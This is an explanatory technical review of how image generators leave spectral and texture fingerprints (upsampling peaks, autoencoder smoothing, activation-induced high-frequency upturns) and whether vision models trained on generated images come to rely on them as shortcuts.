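# Spectral and Texture Fingerprints of Image Generators as Shortcuts for Vision Models

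## Frequencies, textures, generators and shortcuts

An image generator is a neural network that produces new pictures, usually from a written description, after training on a large collection of existing images. Pictures from any one generator share small statistical regularities, visible or not, that camera images lack. These regularities are the generator's fingerprint. Engineers use generated pictures to train vision systems because a generator can supply labelled examples where photographs are scarce, private or expensive to annotate. A system trained this way might come to depend on the fingerprint and then fail on camera images. It might also fail for other reasons, and telling these apart takes some background in how images, generators and trained networks work.

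### Images as sums of waves

A greyscale digital image is a grid of brightness values. The Fourier transform describes the same grid as a weighted sum of sinusoids, in the phrase of Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*: smooth waves of light and dark that cross the picture in different directions. Each wave has a spatial frequency (how many cycles fit into a given distance), an amplitude (how strong its contrast is) and a phase (where its crests fall). Slow waves carry broad shapes, such as a bright sky above dark ground. Fast waves carry hair, gravel and the sharpness of edges. For an image f of M by N pixels, the coefficient of the wave that completes u cycles along one side and v along the other is

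F(u,v) = Σₘ Σₙ f(m,n) · e^(−2πi(um/M + vn/N))

where m runs from 0 to M−1 and n from 0 to N−1. The result is a complex number. Its size |F(u,v)| gives the wave's amplitude and its angle gives the phase. Nothing is lost on the way, since the inverse transform returns the original pixels.

Squaring the amplitude gives the power, P(u,v) = |F(u,v)|². The power spectrum shows how much of an image's variation lies at each spatial frequency, from broad shapes at the low end to pixel-scale detail at the high end. Researchers usually average it over all directions to get a single curve of power against frequency, and often average that curve over many images.

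A pixel grid limits how fine a detail an image can hold. Recording a wave takes at least two samples per cycle, one for the crest and one for the trough, so the fastest wave along a row of pixels alternates between light and dark. This limit of half a cycle per pixel is called the Nyquist frequency. In an image 256 pixels wide, it is 128 cycles across the picture. When a camera samples a scene too coarsely to capture its finer detail, that detail appears as a false, slower wave, an effect called aliasing. Generators have a related problem when they upsample, or enlarge a small grid of values to the size of the image, because this can leave repeating patterns.

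A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves and removes the fast ones, so the picture looks blurred. A high-pass filter does the opposite and leaves thin outlines and grain. With such filters an experimenter can find out which part of the spectrum a network needs. Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, trained some classifiers on images stripped down to the lowest fifth of the range below the Nyquist frequency and others on images with only the highest fifth. (The paper's methods section prints the two ranges the wrong way round.)

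### The power law of natural images

Photographs of everyday scenes have a surprisingly regular power spectrum. As Srivastava, Lee and colleagues (2003), in *On Advances in Statistical Modeling of Natural Images*, give it, power falls with frequency f roughly as

P(f) = A / f^(2−η)

where A reflects the overall contrast and η is a small number that varies with the type of image. Television engineers noticed the pattern in the 1950s, and vision researchers established it for natural images in the late 1980s. With η close to zero, doubling the frequency cuts the power of a wave to a quarter. Between one cycle across a 256-pixel image and the limit of 128 cycles, the power per wave therefore drops by a factor of about 16,000. There are more fast waves than slow ones, though. Each doubling of frequency takes in four times as many waves as the doubling below it, each with a quarter of the power,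 so every doubling contributes the same total. This is what scale invariance means here: zoom in or out, and on average the statistics stay the same.

*On scale-invariant properties in natural images and their simulations* (2022) averaged the spectra of 12,000 small patches and found an exponent close to −2 over more than a tenfold range of frequencies. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) recounts an experiment in which the researcher Ruderman turned every greyscale picture in a collection into pure black and white, and the pattern barely changed, with η moving only from 0.19 to 0.20. The cause of the pattern is less certain than the measurements. One explanation, which *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) repeats, is that scenes are collages of independent objects whose sizes also follow a power law. Others have attributed the pattern to near objects hiding far ones,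 but *Dead leaves and the dirty ground* (2012) concludes that such occlusion is neither necessary nor sufficient.

The power law for natural image spectra holds for large collections, but single images depart from it, as Srivastava and colleagues emphasise. *A toolbox for calculating objective image properties in aesthetics research* (2024) puts the exponent for amplitude between 0.8 and 1.5, with a peak at 1.2. The corresponding exponents for power are twice as large, since power is amplitude squared. The law is also least reliable at high frequencies. In patches cut from one photograph, *Multiscale Relevance of Natural Images* (2023) found an exponent of −2.0 ± 0.1 at low frequencies, but at high frequencies the curve took a shape that the paper attributes to camera calibration, optical blur or later processing. Camera images therefore have technical traces too, so a bend in the spectrum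 does not prove that a picture came from a generator. A fair comparison uses photographs that went through the same resizing and compression.

Power falls so steeply with frequency that natural images have very little power per wave at the finest scales. A generator can therefore make a large relative error in that part of the spectrum while changing each pixel very little. A network that weighs fine detail heavily may detect the error even if people do not notice it.

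### What the spectrum leaves out

Texture means the local statistics of small patches, independent of overall shape and layout, such as the weave of a shirt rather than its cut. *A Parametric Texture Model Based on Joint Statistics of Complex Wavelet Coefficients* (Portilla and Simoncelli, 2000) describes texture images as homogeneous and made of repeated elements, often with some randomness in their position, size, colour and orientation. Two photographs of different parts of the same gravel path differ at almost every pixel but show the same texture. The power spectrum captures some of a texture's properties. Fine textures have more power at high frequencies, regular textures concentrate power in a few peaks, and wood grain has more power in some directions than others, although averaging the spectrum over directions removes that difference.

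The spectrum discards phase. Oppenheim and Lim (1981), in *The Importance of Phase in Signals*, combined the phases of one picture with the amplitudes of another, and vice versa. Each hybrid looked most like the picture that had supplied the phases. Edges and lines form where many waves line up, and phase determines where that happens. Shifting a whole picture sideways changes only the phases. However, *Amplitude swapping*, a documentation page for image-analysis software, notes that amplitude can dominate in textures whose power is concentrated at a few frequencies.

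Phase matters even for textures, where the exact position of each pebble makes no difference. The vision researcher Béla Julesz and colleagues once proposed that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if the textures agree in all their statistics for pairs of pixels. Such textures also have the same power spectrum, because it is the Fourier transform of the covariance between pixels. Julesz and colleagues later refuted their own proposal with textures that looked plainly different despite matching in their pairwise and even three-pixel statistics.

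Portilla and Simoncelli identified what was missing by synthesizing textures. Their program adjusted random noise until it matched a sample texture on 710 measurements, and they then left out one group of measurements at a time. Without the measurements of how strong filter responses cluster at neighbouring positions, orientations and scales, high-contrast spots no longer fell along lines or edges. When they left out those relating the phase of coarse waves to the phase of fine waves, the textures lost their detailed shadows and looked much flatter. So a generator could reproduce the average power spectrum of photographs exactly and still get their textures wrong, and its fingerprint could lie in relations between waves that the spectrum does not record.

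### How generators make pictures, and how the pictures become training data

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks that compete during training. The generator turns a list of random numbers into a small grid of values, then enlarges the grid layer by layer into a full image. The discriminator receives both real photographs and generated images and learns to tell them apart. Each round of training adjusts the generator so that the discriminator becomes more likely to classify generated images as real. After training, the generator produces an image in a single pass, without the discriminator. Training removes many of the traces that the discriminator can detect, so a fingerprint that survives is typically one that the discriminator missed or that the generator's design makes hard to avoid.

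A latent diffusion model works mostly on a compressed version of the image. Its autoencoder consists of two networks, an encoder that compresses an image x into a smaller set of numbers z, the latent code, and a decoder that restores an approximation x̂. *Image Generation Models* (Shirvani, 2026) explains that, in the simplest version, training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂, which pulls uncertain detail towards an average and makes the result blurry. A third network, the denoiser, learns to remove noise added to latent codes. To make a new picture, the system starts with a code of pure noise, the denoiser cleans it up over a number of steps guided by the text prompt, and the decoder turns the finished code into pixels. Generation does not use the encoder, but every picture passes through the same decoder, so the decoder is an obvious place to look for a shared fingerprint.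 Researchers can also pass a real photograph through the encoder and decoder with no denoising in between, a useful experiment called the autoencoder round trip. The restored photograph keeps nearly all of its content but now carries the decoder's fingerprint.

Generated images are easy to turn into training data for classification, because the prompt names the object and so doubles as the label. Adamkiewicz and colleagues picked 200 classes from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and had each of thirteen generators produce 500 images per class. The prompt was either the class name alone or the class name followed by a detailed caption that a language model had written about a real photograph. The team then trained classifiers on the 100,000 images from each generator and measured their accuracy on real photographs of the same classes, called the synthetic-to-real accuracy.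 Training a model to detect or segment objects also requires boxes or outlines, which the team produced by running a separate model, SAM3, on the generated images.

The team chose which version of each classifier to keep by testing it during training on more generated images rather than on photographs, as anyone without real data would have to do. But a classifier that relied on a pattern specific to the generator's images would easily pass this test, and the problem would appear only on real images.

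### Shortcuts, and the difference between present and used

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes this kind of failure in general terms. It defines a shortcut as a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in the conditions where people use the model. In its best-known example, a network learns to recognise cows by the grass that appears in most photographs of them, and then misclassifies a cow on a beach. A medical case it cites is closer to the problem of generated images, because the cue was where the image came from. A classifier detected pneumonia well on X-rays from the hospitals that had supplied its training data, but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals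 than at others.

A generator's fingerprint also reveals an image's source, G, meaning whether the image is real or generated. Forensic classifiers are trained to predict G and often succeed. Perception models are instead trained for tasks such as classifying, detecting or segmenting objects. A forensic classifier's success in finding the fingerprint does not show that a perception model trained on the same images relies on it.

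In a toy experiment, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. A network could have used any of three cues: shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or location, since stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. Theirs relied on location, and its performance fell to chance once they controlled for location. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken that shortcut. The cue a model uses therefore depends on its design as well as on the data. Ordinary test images contain the same coincidences as the training set, so only images that break those coincidences can reveal the cue. The same paper recommends revealing differences between two datasets by training a classifier to separate them, and a forensic classifier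 does this for real and generated images. But showing that a perception model relies on the difference requires changing the fingerprint while keeping the content fixed and checking whether the model's answers change.

### Three ways to fail on real images

A perception model trained on generated images may do well on generated images and poorly on photographs for different reasons. It may rely on the generator's fingerprint and give wrong answers when the fingerprint is missing. The generator may also have destroyed useful detail. If every generated bird has smeared feathers, the model can't learn the feather patterns that separate two species, and it can fail without relying on any artificial trace. Or the problem may be the content of the images. Generated kitchens may all be tidy and well lit, or the generator may draw the wrong object for an ambiguous word. A model trained on flawless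 photographs of the same scenes would have the same problem.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Varying or removing the fingerprint should help a model that relies on it, but it cannot add details, such as feathers, that the generator never drew. Better prompts can widen the range of scenes but may not help with either of the other faults.

Published experiments do not always divide the problem this way. Adamkiewicz and colleagues also list three possible causes: distorted texture and structure, distorted high frequencies, and content that has drifted or narrowed. The third matches the problem of content well, but the first two describe where in the image the fault lies, not what it does to the model. If a classifier trained on the high frequencies of generated images fails on those of photographs, it may have learned to use an artificial pattern or had too little real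 detail to learn from. Even the autoencoder round trip does not cleanly separate these explanations, because it removes some real detail while adding the fingerprint.

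## How upsampling leaves repeating patterns

Generators usually enlarge their starting grid by doubling its width and height several times. Each doubling adds three new pixels for every existing one, and the generator fills them in by the same rule across the whole image. This leaves a repeating pattern, which is the best-understood kind of fingerprint.

### Zeros between the pixels

Many early GANs upsampled with transposed convolution, also called deconvolution. It inserts zeros between the existing values, then slides a small set of learned weights, the kernel, over the result to fill in the gaps.

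Call the original row x(n) and the stretched row y, so that y(2n) = x(n) and every odd-numbered value of y is zero. At frequency ω, measured so that π is the Nyquist frequency, the Fourier transform of y is

Y(ω) = Σₘ y(m) · e^(−iωm) = Σₙ x(n) · e^(−iω·2n) = X(2ω)

because the zeros add nothing to the sum. The transform of any sampled row repeats every 2π, so X(2ω) repeats every π. Whatever x contained near frequency zero therefore appears twice in y: once near zero, where it belongs, and once near π, among the fastest waves the grid can hold. The copy is as strong as the original. Zhang, Karaman and Chang (2019), in *Detecting and Simulating Artifacts in GAN Fake Images*, prove the same thing for the discrete transform, where the longer row's spectrum is simply the shorter row's spectrum written out twice.

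Zero insertion turns a flat grey row, 1, 1, 1, 1, into 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. In the eight-point Fourier transform of the new row, the coefficient at k = 0 is the sum of the values, which is 4. The coefficient at k = 4 measures the wave that alternates at every pixel, so it is the same sum with alternating plus and minus signs. All the ones fall on plus signs, so this coefficient is also 4. The other six are zero, so the new row is an equal mixture of flat grey and the finest possible stripes.

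The kernel now has to remove the stripes. The kernel (1, 1) does this by adding each value to its neighbour, which gives 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, and the transform has 8 at k = 0 and 0 at k = 4. If training produces (1, 0.8) instead, the row becomes 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8 and so on, and the transform has 7.2 at k = 0 and 0.8 at k = 4. In general, a kernel leaves flat areas free of stripes only if its even-numbered weights have the same sum as its odd-numbered ones, and ordinary training does not enforce exact equality.

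The leftover has only 1/81 of the power of the average brightness, but that is still a lot at a frequency where photographs have little power.

Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, describe how the same fault looks in an image. A kernel three pixels wide that moves in steps of two reaches some output pixels twice as often as others. In two dimensions the imbalance grows to a factor of four and produces a checkerboard. A kernel four pixels wide covers every pixel equally, but its learned weights can still be uneven, which leaves a milder pattern. The pattern is most visible in strong colours. The network's layers typically add a learned constant that supplies the average colour, so the upsampling layers contribute more the further a colour lies from that average.

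### Grids of peaks

In a two-dimensional image, zero insertion leaves three of every four pixels at zero, and the transform becomes Y(u,v) = X(2u,2v). The kernel then has to suppress three unwanted copies of the low frequencies, which appear at the highest horizontal, vertical and diagonal frequencies.

Further doublings spread the leftover peaks across the spectrum. A second zero insertion turns the faulty row 1, 0.8, 1, 0.8 into 1, 0, 0.8, 0, 1, 0, 0.8, 0. The transform has 3.6 at k = 0 and k = 4, as before, but also 0.4 at k = 2 and k = 6, which together describe a pattern that repeats every four pixels. Even the ideal kernel (1, 1) removes only the peak at k = 4. Its output is 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8, so the first stage's error remains, with its period doubled from two pixels to four. After three doublings, an image can carry patterns with periods of two, four and eight pixels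 in both directions, which appear in the spectrum as a regular grid of peaks.

Odena and colleagues saw this progression in their GANs. With deconvolution in the last two layers, the images had patterns with periods of two and four pixels. With deconvolution in the last layer only, the four-pixel pattern disappeared, and when every layer used resizing followed by convolution, both patterns disappeared. Generators with random weights produced the patterns before any training, so competition with the discriminator can't be the cause. The patterns also appeared in the output of networks that repaint photographs in an artist's style. Zhang and colleagues examined the spectrum of a face made by a generator with two upsampling stages and found bright blobs at the frequencies of a four-pixel pattern.

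### Smoother ways to enlarge a grid

The obvious remedy is to replace the learned kernel with a fixed one that always cancels the stripes. Nearest-neighbour upsampling copies each pixel into the gaps beside it, which is equivalent to inserting zeros and then applying the kernel (1, 1). Bilinear upsampling fills each gap with the average of its neighbours. Binomial upsampling blurs more, with weights such as 1, 4, 6, 4, 1.

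All of these kernels leave a flat area flat, but they differ in how they treat everything else. For example, when a wave repeats every eight pixels in the enlarged row, zero insertion adds an unwanted copy of it at three eighths of a cycle per pixel. The table gives the share of each wave's amplitude that remains after filtering with each kernel.

| Method | Overall kernel | Wanted wave | Unwanted copy |
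|---|---|---|---|
| Zero insertion alone | none | 100% | 100% |
| Nearest neighbour | (1, 1) | 92% | 38% |
| Bilinear | (1, 2, 1)/2 | 85% | 15% |
| Nearest neighbour, then a (1, 2, 1) blur | (1, 3, 3, 1)/4 | 79% | 6% |
| Nearest neighbour, then a binomial blur | (1, 5, 10, 10, 5, 1)/16 | 67% | 1% |

Heavier blurring removes more of the copy but also removes genuine detail, which later layers have to put back. Durall, Keuper and Keuper measured both effects in *Watch your Up-Convolution* (2020). They shrank photographs to half size and trained a small network to restore them with a single upsampling step. The restored images had far too much high-frequency power with transposed convolution and too little with interpolation. Four GANs that used transposed convolution to generate faces also produced too much. Excess high-frequency power is therefore not a reliable mark of a generated image,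 because generated images can have too much or too little depending on how the generator upsamples.

Frank, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020) surveyed a wider range of GANs in *Leveraging Frequency Analysis for Deep Fake Image Recognition*. They averaged the spectra of 10,000 dog pictures from each of four GANs and often found a grid-like pattern, even though three of the four no longer used transposed convolution. Replacing it had removed the visible checkerboards but left the trace in the spectrum.

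The team then trained three versions of StyleGAN on photographs of bedrooms. The first used nearest-neighbour upsampling, the second kept StyleGAN's usual method (which the paper calls bilinear and which corresponds to the fourth row of the table), and the third used the binomial blur of the last row. The average spectrum was smoother in each successive version. A simple linear classifier using the spectra distinguished generated bedrooms from real ones with 98.2% accuracy for the nearest-neighbour version, 86.0% for the usual one and 84.2% for the binomial one.

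The last step is surprisingly small, given that the binomial kernel lets through so much less of the copy. Frank and colleagues found that the frequencies their classifier relied on still formed a grid for the binomial version. This is partly because they took the logarithm of every coefficient and rescaled it to a common spread, so a faint but regular trace could count as much as a strong one. A perception model receives pixels, with no such amplification. The same kind of linear classifier did much worse on pixels, at 74.8%, 62.1% and 52.6%, the last close to guessing. But convolutional networks can pick out fine patterns themselves, so these scores don't show that a perception model can't detect the trace.

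Zhang and colleagues tested the role of upsampling by building versions of CycleGAN, which converts images of one kind into another, such as horses into zebras, with either transposed convolution or nearest-neighbour upsampling. A forensic classifier trained on spectra from the transposed-convolution version scored 93.1% on images from that version but only 54.0% on images from the nearest-neighbour version. The task and the data were the same, so the classifier had evidently learned something specific to the upsampling method.

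### Is the generator to blame?

These experiments show that upsampling can leave a trace. They don't explain why training fails to remove it, since a GAN's discriminator is supposed to penalise any difference from real images.

*A Closer Look at Fourier Spectrum Discrepancies for CNN-generated Images Detection* (Chandrasegaran, Tran and Cheung, 2021) traces excess power at the highest frequencies to the generator's last upsampling step, which can be replaced. Earlier papers had suggested that convolutional generators are inherently unable to reproduce the fall in power at these frequencies. The team reasoned that the excess must arise in the last upsampling step because only the final layers work at full resolution. They changed only that step in three GANs that generated faces, varying the upsampling method, kernel size and number of convolutions. All the set-ups with zero insertion had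 the excess, while 22 of the 24 with nearest-neighbour or bilinear upsampling avoided it.

The change also defeated a forensic classifier that relied on the shape of the spectrum at high frequencies. The classifier caught between 68% and 99.9% of the faces made with zero insertion, but fewer than 1% of those made with interpolation. For StarGAN, which edits existing face photographs, bilinear upsampling worked but nearest-neighbour upsampling did not, and the paper does not explain why.

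This is a convincing counterexample to the claim of inherent inability, but it doesn't show that the images had no fingerprint left. The team judged the match by eye, using curves averaged over all directions, and concentrated on the top quarter of the frequency range. An isolated peak nearly vanishes in such an average, and errors from earlier upsampling stages appear at lower frequencies, as the four-pixel pattern above does. The smooth curves here are therefore compatible with the grids that Frank and colleagues saw in generators with interpolation.

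In *On the Frequency Bias of Generative Models*, Schwarz, Liao and Geiger (2021) studied the GAN's generator and discriminator separately. They trained the generator alone to reproduce ten fixed images pixel by pixel. Some of these were artificial images with one strong band of low frequencies and another of high frequencies. Generators with bilinear or nearest-neighbour upsampling learned the low band first, and the bilinear one reproduced the high band poorly throughout training. With zero insertion, the generator learned both bands at about the same pace but left a large error at the highest frequency.

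The team then added a penalty on errors in the logarithm of the power spectrum, which makes errors count even where there is little power. The peak from zero insertion disappeared, showing that the learned kernels could cancel the checkerboard when the training objective penalized it enough. An ordinary pixel-by-pixel comparison barely penalizes such a faint pattern.

To study the discriminator on its own, Schwarz and colleagues removed the generator and used the discriminator's feedback to adjust an image's pixels directly. The feedback corrected high frequencies as readily as low ones when their power was high, but it failed where the power was low, as it is at the high frequencies of photographs. Discriminators also shrink the image as they process it, which added further errors to the feedback. On small face images, a discriminator that did not shrink the image led to more accurate reconstructions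 than any of the three usual designs. Odena and colleagues had seen a related effect in 2016. A discriminator whose first layer moved in steps of two pixels could cause strong two-pixel patterns in a generator not otherwise prone to them.

These results suggest that both proposed causes contribute. Upsampling determines which errors a generator makes by default, but which of them get corrected depends on the discriminator, which is worst at detecting faint errors at high frequencies.

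### Training against the spectrum

If the usual training objective overlooks the spectrum, one can add a term that measures it. Durall and colleagues did this with

L = L_generator + λ · L_spectral

where L_spectral compares the direction-averaged spectrum of the generated images with the mean spectrum of 1,000 real ones, and λ sets how much the comparison counts. In their small restoration network the penalty could not correct the distortion with three-by-three kernels, whether the network had one such layer or three. Three layers of five-by-five kernels reduced it greatly. GANs with both the larger kernels and the penalty produced spectra close to those of real faces, and their training was more stable.

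The penalty's contribution to this success is doubtful. Chandrasegaran and colleagues examined the published code and reported that the spectral term supplied no gradient, so it only scaled the ordinary loss up or down and could not guide changes to the generator's spectrum. The code also used nearest-neighbour upsampling with three five-by-five convolutions at the end, and they argue that this change alone is enough. Their results only partly support this, since one of the three GANs, DCGAN, still had a mismatch with that exact arrangement.

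Other attempts had mixed results. Frank and colleagues tried a spectral penalty and, separately, a second discriminator that saw only spectra. Each either had no effect or dominated the training and made it collapse. Schwarz and colleagues had more success adding a second discriminator to trained copies of StyleGAN2. They measured the spectral mismatch by how accurately a simple classifier could tell real from generated images by the high end of the spectrum, where 50%, or chance, would be ideal. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares generated images as a group with real ones. A lower FID is better. On dog pictures, the classifier's accuracy fell from 92% to 66%, but FID worsened from 7.4 to 12.1. On large images of human faces, FID rose only from 2.8 to 3.1, but accuracy also fell only from 99% to 94%.

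The difficulty arises partly because the averaged spectrum ignores phase and direction. In the tests without a generator, the extra discriminator brought the spectra closer to the target, but the images looked worse.

Durall and colleagues concluded from the distorted spectra that all approaches to generating training data were "fundamentally flawed", but their experiments do not support so broad a claim. The experiments show that the generated images differ from photographs, but the team did not train a perception model on them and so could not tell whether the difference would affect one.

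### Activations and alias-free designs

StyleGAN2's spectrum is hard to explain by upsampling alone. The model enlarges its grids with bilinear interpolation, which should leave too little power at the highest frequencies, yet Schwarz and colleagues found a peak there.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Tail Auxiliary Learning for AI-Generated Image Detection*, propose a different cause. They report that the averaged spectra of photographs fall all the way to the highest frequency, while those of generated images turn upwards just before the end. They found this upturn in GANs, in diffusion models and in autoregressive models, which build an image piece by piece. Their explanation is the activation function, a simple nonlinear rule that a network applies to each value between convolutions. A convolution can only strengthen or weaken waves that are already there, but a nonlinear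 rule creates new ones. Squaring a wave is the simplest case:

cos²(kt) = ½ + ½ · cos(2kt)

The result contains a wave at twice the frequency. If the rule is a polynomial of degree d, each layer can multiply the highest frequency by d. Later convolutions may pass the new waves on.

To test this, Li and colleagues replaced the activations in the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a latent diffusion model. The upturn almost disappeared when they removed the nonlinearity, and it grew when they used two activation functions that change more abruptly. Replacing the trained weights with random ones weakened it substantially. Changing the activations also changes everything else the network computes, so the test is stronger evidence that the upturn depends on the activations than of how they produce it. The derivation also leaves out upsampling, normalisation and attention. Still, it could explain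 an excess in generators that never insert zeros.

Aliasing occurs when a generator creates frequencies too high for the pixel grid to represent. StyleGAN3 (2021), the best-known generator designed to prevent this, temporarily enlarges the grid around each activation and filters out the excess frequencies before shrinking it again. This largely fixed a visible fault in its predecessor, where details such as hair stuck to fixed pixel positions while the face moved. But StyleGAN3 was designed to fix that fault, and a generator can do so without producing images that have the power spectrum of a photograph.

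### Peaks in newer generators

Diffusion models have largely replaced GANs for making pictures from text. *S^2F-Net* (2026) reports that the average spectra of diffusion models lack the clusters of high-frequency energy typical of GANs, but they can still have narrow peaks. In *Beyond Spectral Peaks* (2025), Mandelli, Vila-Portela and colleagues averaged spectra from several popular generators, including Stable Diffusion 3.5, Flux 1.1 Pro and DALL·E 3, after filtering out most of the visible content. All of them had strong peaks, but the spacing varied by generator. Such peaks typically correspond to patterns that repeat every 4, 8 or 16 pixels, as one would expect from repeatedly doubling the resolution. Researchers generally attribute them to upsampling in the decoder, although the training images may contribute too.

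Mandelli and colleagues also built a detector with no learned parts, which averages the strength of the spectrum at the points of a regular grid. They set its threshold so that it wrongly flagged 5% of real images. With a grid for patterns that repeat every eight pixels, it detected every image from Flux 1.1 Pro and Midjourney, but only 59% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 54% of those from SDXL, an earlier version of Stable Diffusion. With a grid for sixteen-pixel patterns, it detected 97% of the Stable Diffusion 3.5 images. The peaks are therefore common, but their strength and position vary between generators, so a network that relied on one generator's grid might not find it in another's images.

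The newest generators in that comparison date from 2024. Those released in 2025 and 2026 may also leave these peaks if they still enlarge a small latent grid through a learned decoder, but this is an inference from their design.

The images in these tests were also uncompressed and at their original size, which training images often are not. JPEG compression works in eight-by-eight pixel blocks and leaves its own grid in both photographs and generated images, while resizing moves or smears the peaks. Frank and colleagues trained a small network on spectra to decide which of four GANs, if any, had produced a picture of a bedroom. It was right 99.6% of the time on clean images. Accuracy fell to 71.9% when they compressed about half of the test images, but recovered to 94.8% when they trained the network on similarly compressed images, so some of the trace was still usable after compression.

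## What autoencoders and denoisers remove and add

Upsampling accounts for the regular peaks in a generated image's spectrum, but a latent diffusion model also changes the spectrum in other ways. The encoder isn't used during generation, but it still limits the detail in generated images, because the denoiser can only learn detail that the encoder's latent codes contain.

### What the encoder discards

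The encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 shrinks each side of a photograph by a factor of eight and stores four numbers, called channels, at each position of the smaller grid. A block of eight by eight pixels holds 192 colour values, so the encoder stores one number for every 48 colour values in the photograph. FLUX.1, a newer generator, has 16 channels, or one number for every 12 colour values.

The smaller grid also has a lower Nyquist frequency: half a cycle per grid position, or one cycle per 16 pixels of the photograph. Finer waves can't appear as waves across the grid, so the encoder has to encode them in the channel values, and the decoder has to rebuild them from those values.

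Sensor noise is the hardest part of a photograph for an autoencoder to preserve. It varies from pixel to pixel regardless of the scene, so storing it would take many numbers, and losing it barely changes how the picture looks. In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) checked photographs for the fixed pattern of small brightness errors that each camera sensor leaves. Photographs processed by a latent diffusion model no longer matched their camera's pattern.

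Even so, the codes' spectra resemble those of photographs. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) gives a power-law exponent of −1.29 for the codes of SDXL, against about −2 for photographs. *Spectral Progressive Diffusion for Efficient Image and Video Generation* (2026) finds about −1.9 for FLUX.1 and −2.4 for the video generator Wan 2.1. Another autoencoder, VA-VAE, aligns its codes with the features of DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels. According to *Spectrum Matching* (2026), its codes follow a flatter power law than photographs, with an exponent about one unit closer to zero. These figures come from different image collections, so small differences between them mean little. But a flatter spectrum leaves the denoiser with relatively more fine structure to reproduce.

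### Why squared error favours averages

Suppose a pixel in a patch of grain has a brightness of either 90 or 110, with equal probability, and the autoencoder's code does not record which. If the decoder outputs 110, its squared error is 0 half the time and 400 the other half, or 200 on average. If it outputs 100, the error is always 100. Training on squared error therefore pushes the decoder towards 100 for every such pixel, a brightness that never occurs in the original. The grain turns into flat grey.

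Partial information helps only partly. Say the code contains a hint that is right 80% of the time. The best output is then 0.8 × 110 + 0.2 × 90 = 106 when the hint favours the brighter value, and 94 otherwise. The original brightness had a variance of 10² = 100, while the output has a variance of 6² = 36. The missing 64 is the uncertainty that remains once the decoder has the hint. In general,

Var(x) = Var(E[x|z]) + E[Var(x|z)]

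where x is the original value, z is the latent code and E[x|z] is the average of all originals compatible with that code. A decoder that outputs this average keeps the first term and loses the second.

Nebioglu and colleagues apply the same law to each Fourier coefficient. The spectral shift is the change from the originals to their reconstructions in average power, S(ω) = E[|F(ω)|²]. If the decoder outputs the average and the code carries no information about sensor noise, S must fall at the frequencies where noise dominates, which are mostly high.

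Real autoencoders satisfy those conditions only roughly. Their training usually adds an adversarial loss, in which a discriminator penalises flat grey where there should be grain, so the decoder learns to produce plausible grain. The total power may then be right even though the detail differs from the photograph's.

Measurements therefore differ. *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (Mukhopadhyay, Mai and colleagues, 2026) found no shortage of high-frequency power in reconstructions from the autoencoders of two latent diffusion models, DiT and REPA-E. *VAE Rhythm* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,500 pairs of originals and reconstructions from video autoencoders. The reconstruction had less fine detail in 98% of pairs and less noise in 95%. A shortage of high-frequency power is good evidence of lost detail, but detail may also be lost when the spectrum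 looks normal.

### What the denoiser changes

The denoiser also trains on squared error. It receives a code zₜ mixed with random noise ε and has to predict the noise, which amounts to predicting the clean code. Its loss is

L = E‖ε − ε_θ(zₜ, t)‖²

where ε_θ is the network's prediction and t indicates how much noise there is. When the noise is heavy, many clean codes are compatible with the same input, and the best single answer is a blurry average of them.

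After estimating that average, the system removes only a little noise and runs the denoiser again, and fewer clean codes remain possible with each step. A perfect denoiser taking enough small steps would produce codes with the full variance of the originals. Any variance missing at the end therefore comes from an imperfect network or too few steps, and is not an inevitable result of squared error.

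Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Order within Chaos*, claiming to prove that diffusion suppresses local high-frequency variance. But their proof assumes that neighbouring pixels differ more in authentic regions than in generated ones. They support this assumption by arguing, plausibly, that networks tend to learn low frequencies before high ones and that a smooth decoder acts as a low-pass filter. These reasons make a shortage of high-frequency variance likely, but they don't establish how large it is.

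*SPAE* (Huang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) measured the denoiser's contribution more directly, by comparing the spectra of generated codes with those of the encoder's codes for real images of the same ImageNet classes. For an ordinary autoencoder, the two spectra nearly matched, with minor deviations at high frequencies. For a representation autoencoder, which uses a pretrained vision network such as DINOv2 as its encoder, the generated codes had clearly less power from the middle frequencies upwards.

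The codes of a representation autoencoder have many more channels, and the denoiser handled the extra detail poorly. Compressing the codes to 64 channels narrowed the gap considerably. As the number of channels increased from 32 to 128, reconstructions of real images improved steadily, but generated images got worse. An encoder that keeps more detail therefore doesn't guarantee more detailed generated images, because the denoiser may fail to reproduce that detail.

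Errors in the codes can appear at scales broader than single pixels. If the code grid is one-eighth the picture's width and height, even its shortest wave spans 16 pixels of the picture. In *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026) ran the denoising process backwards on real photographs, part of the way to pure noise, and then forwards again. The regenerated pictures kept their content when the process went no more than 60% of the way back, but they differed from the originals mainly at low and middle frequencies, where large pretrained vision models can pick up the difference. The regenerated pictures' codes also had less variance and varied in fewer independent directions.

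### What the decoder adds

In *Intriguing properties of synthetic images* (2023), Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues linked the position of spectral peaks to the decoder. They removed most of the visible content from 1,000 images per generator and averaged the spectra of what remained. Two latent diffusion models whose decoders enlarged the latent grid fourfold had peaks at multiples of a quarter of a cycle per pixel. A third, with eightfold enlargement, had peaks at multiples of an eighth. The two autoregressive generators in the study, Taming Transformers and DALL·E Mini, had peaks that resembled each other, as one would expect from systems with the same kind of decoder.

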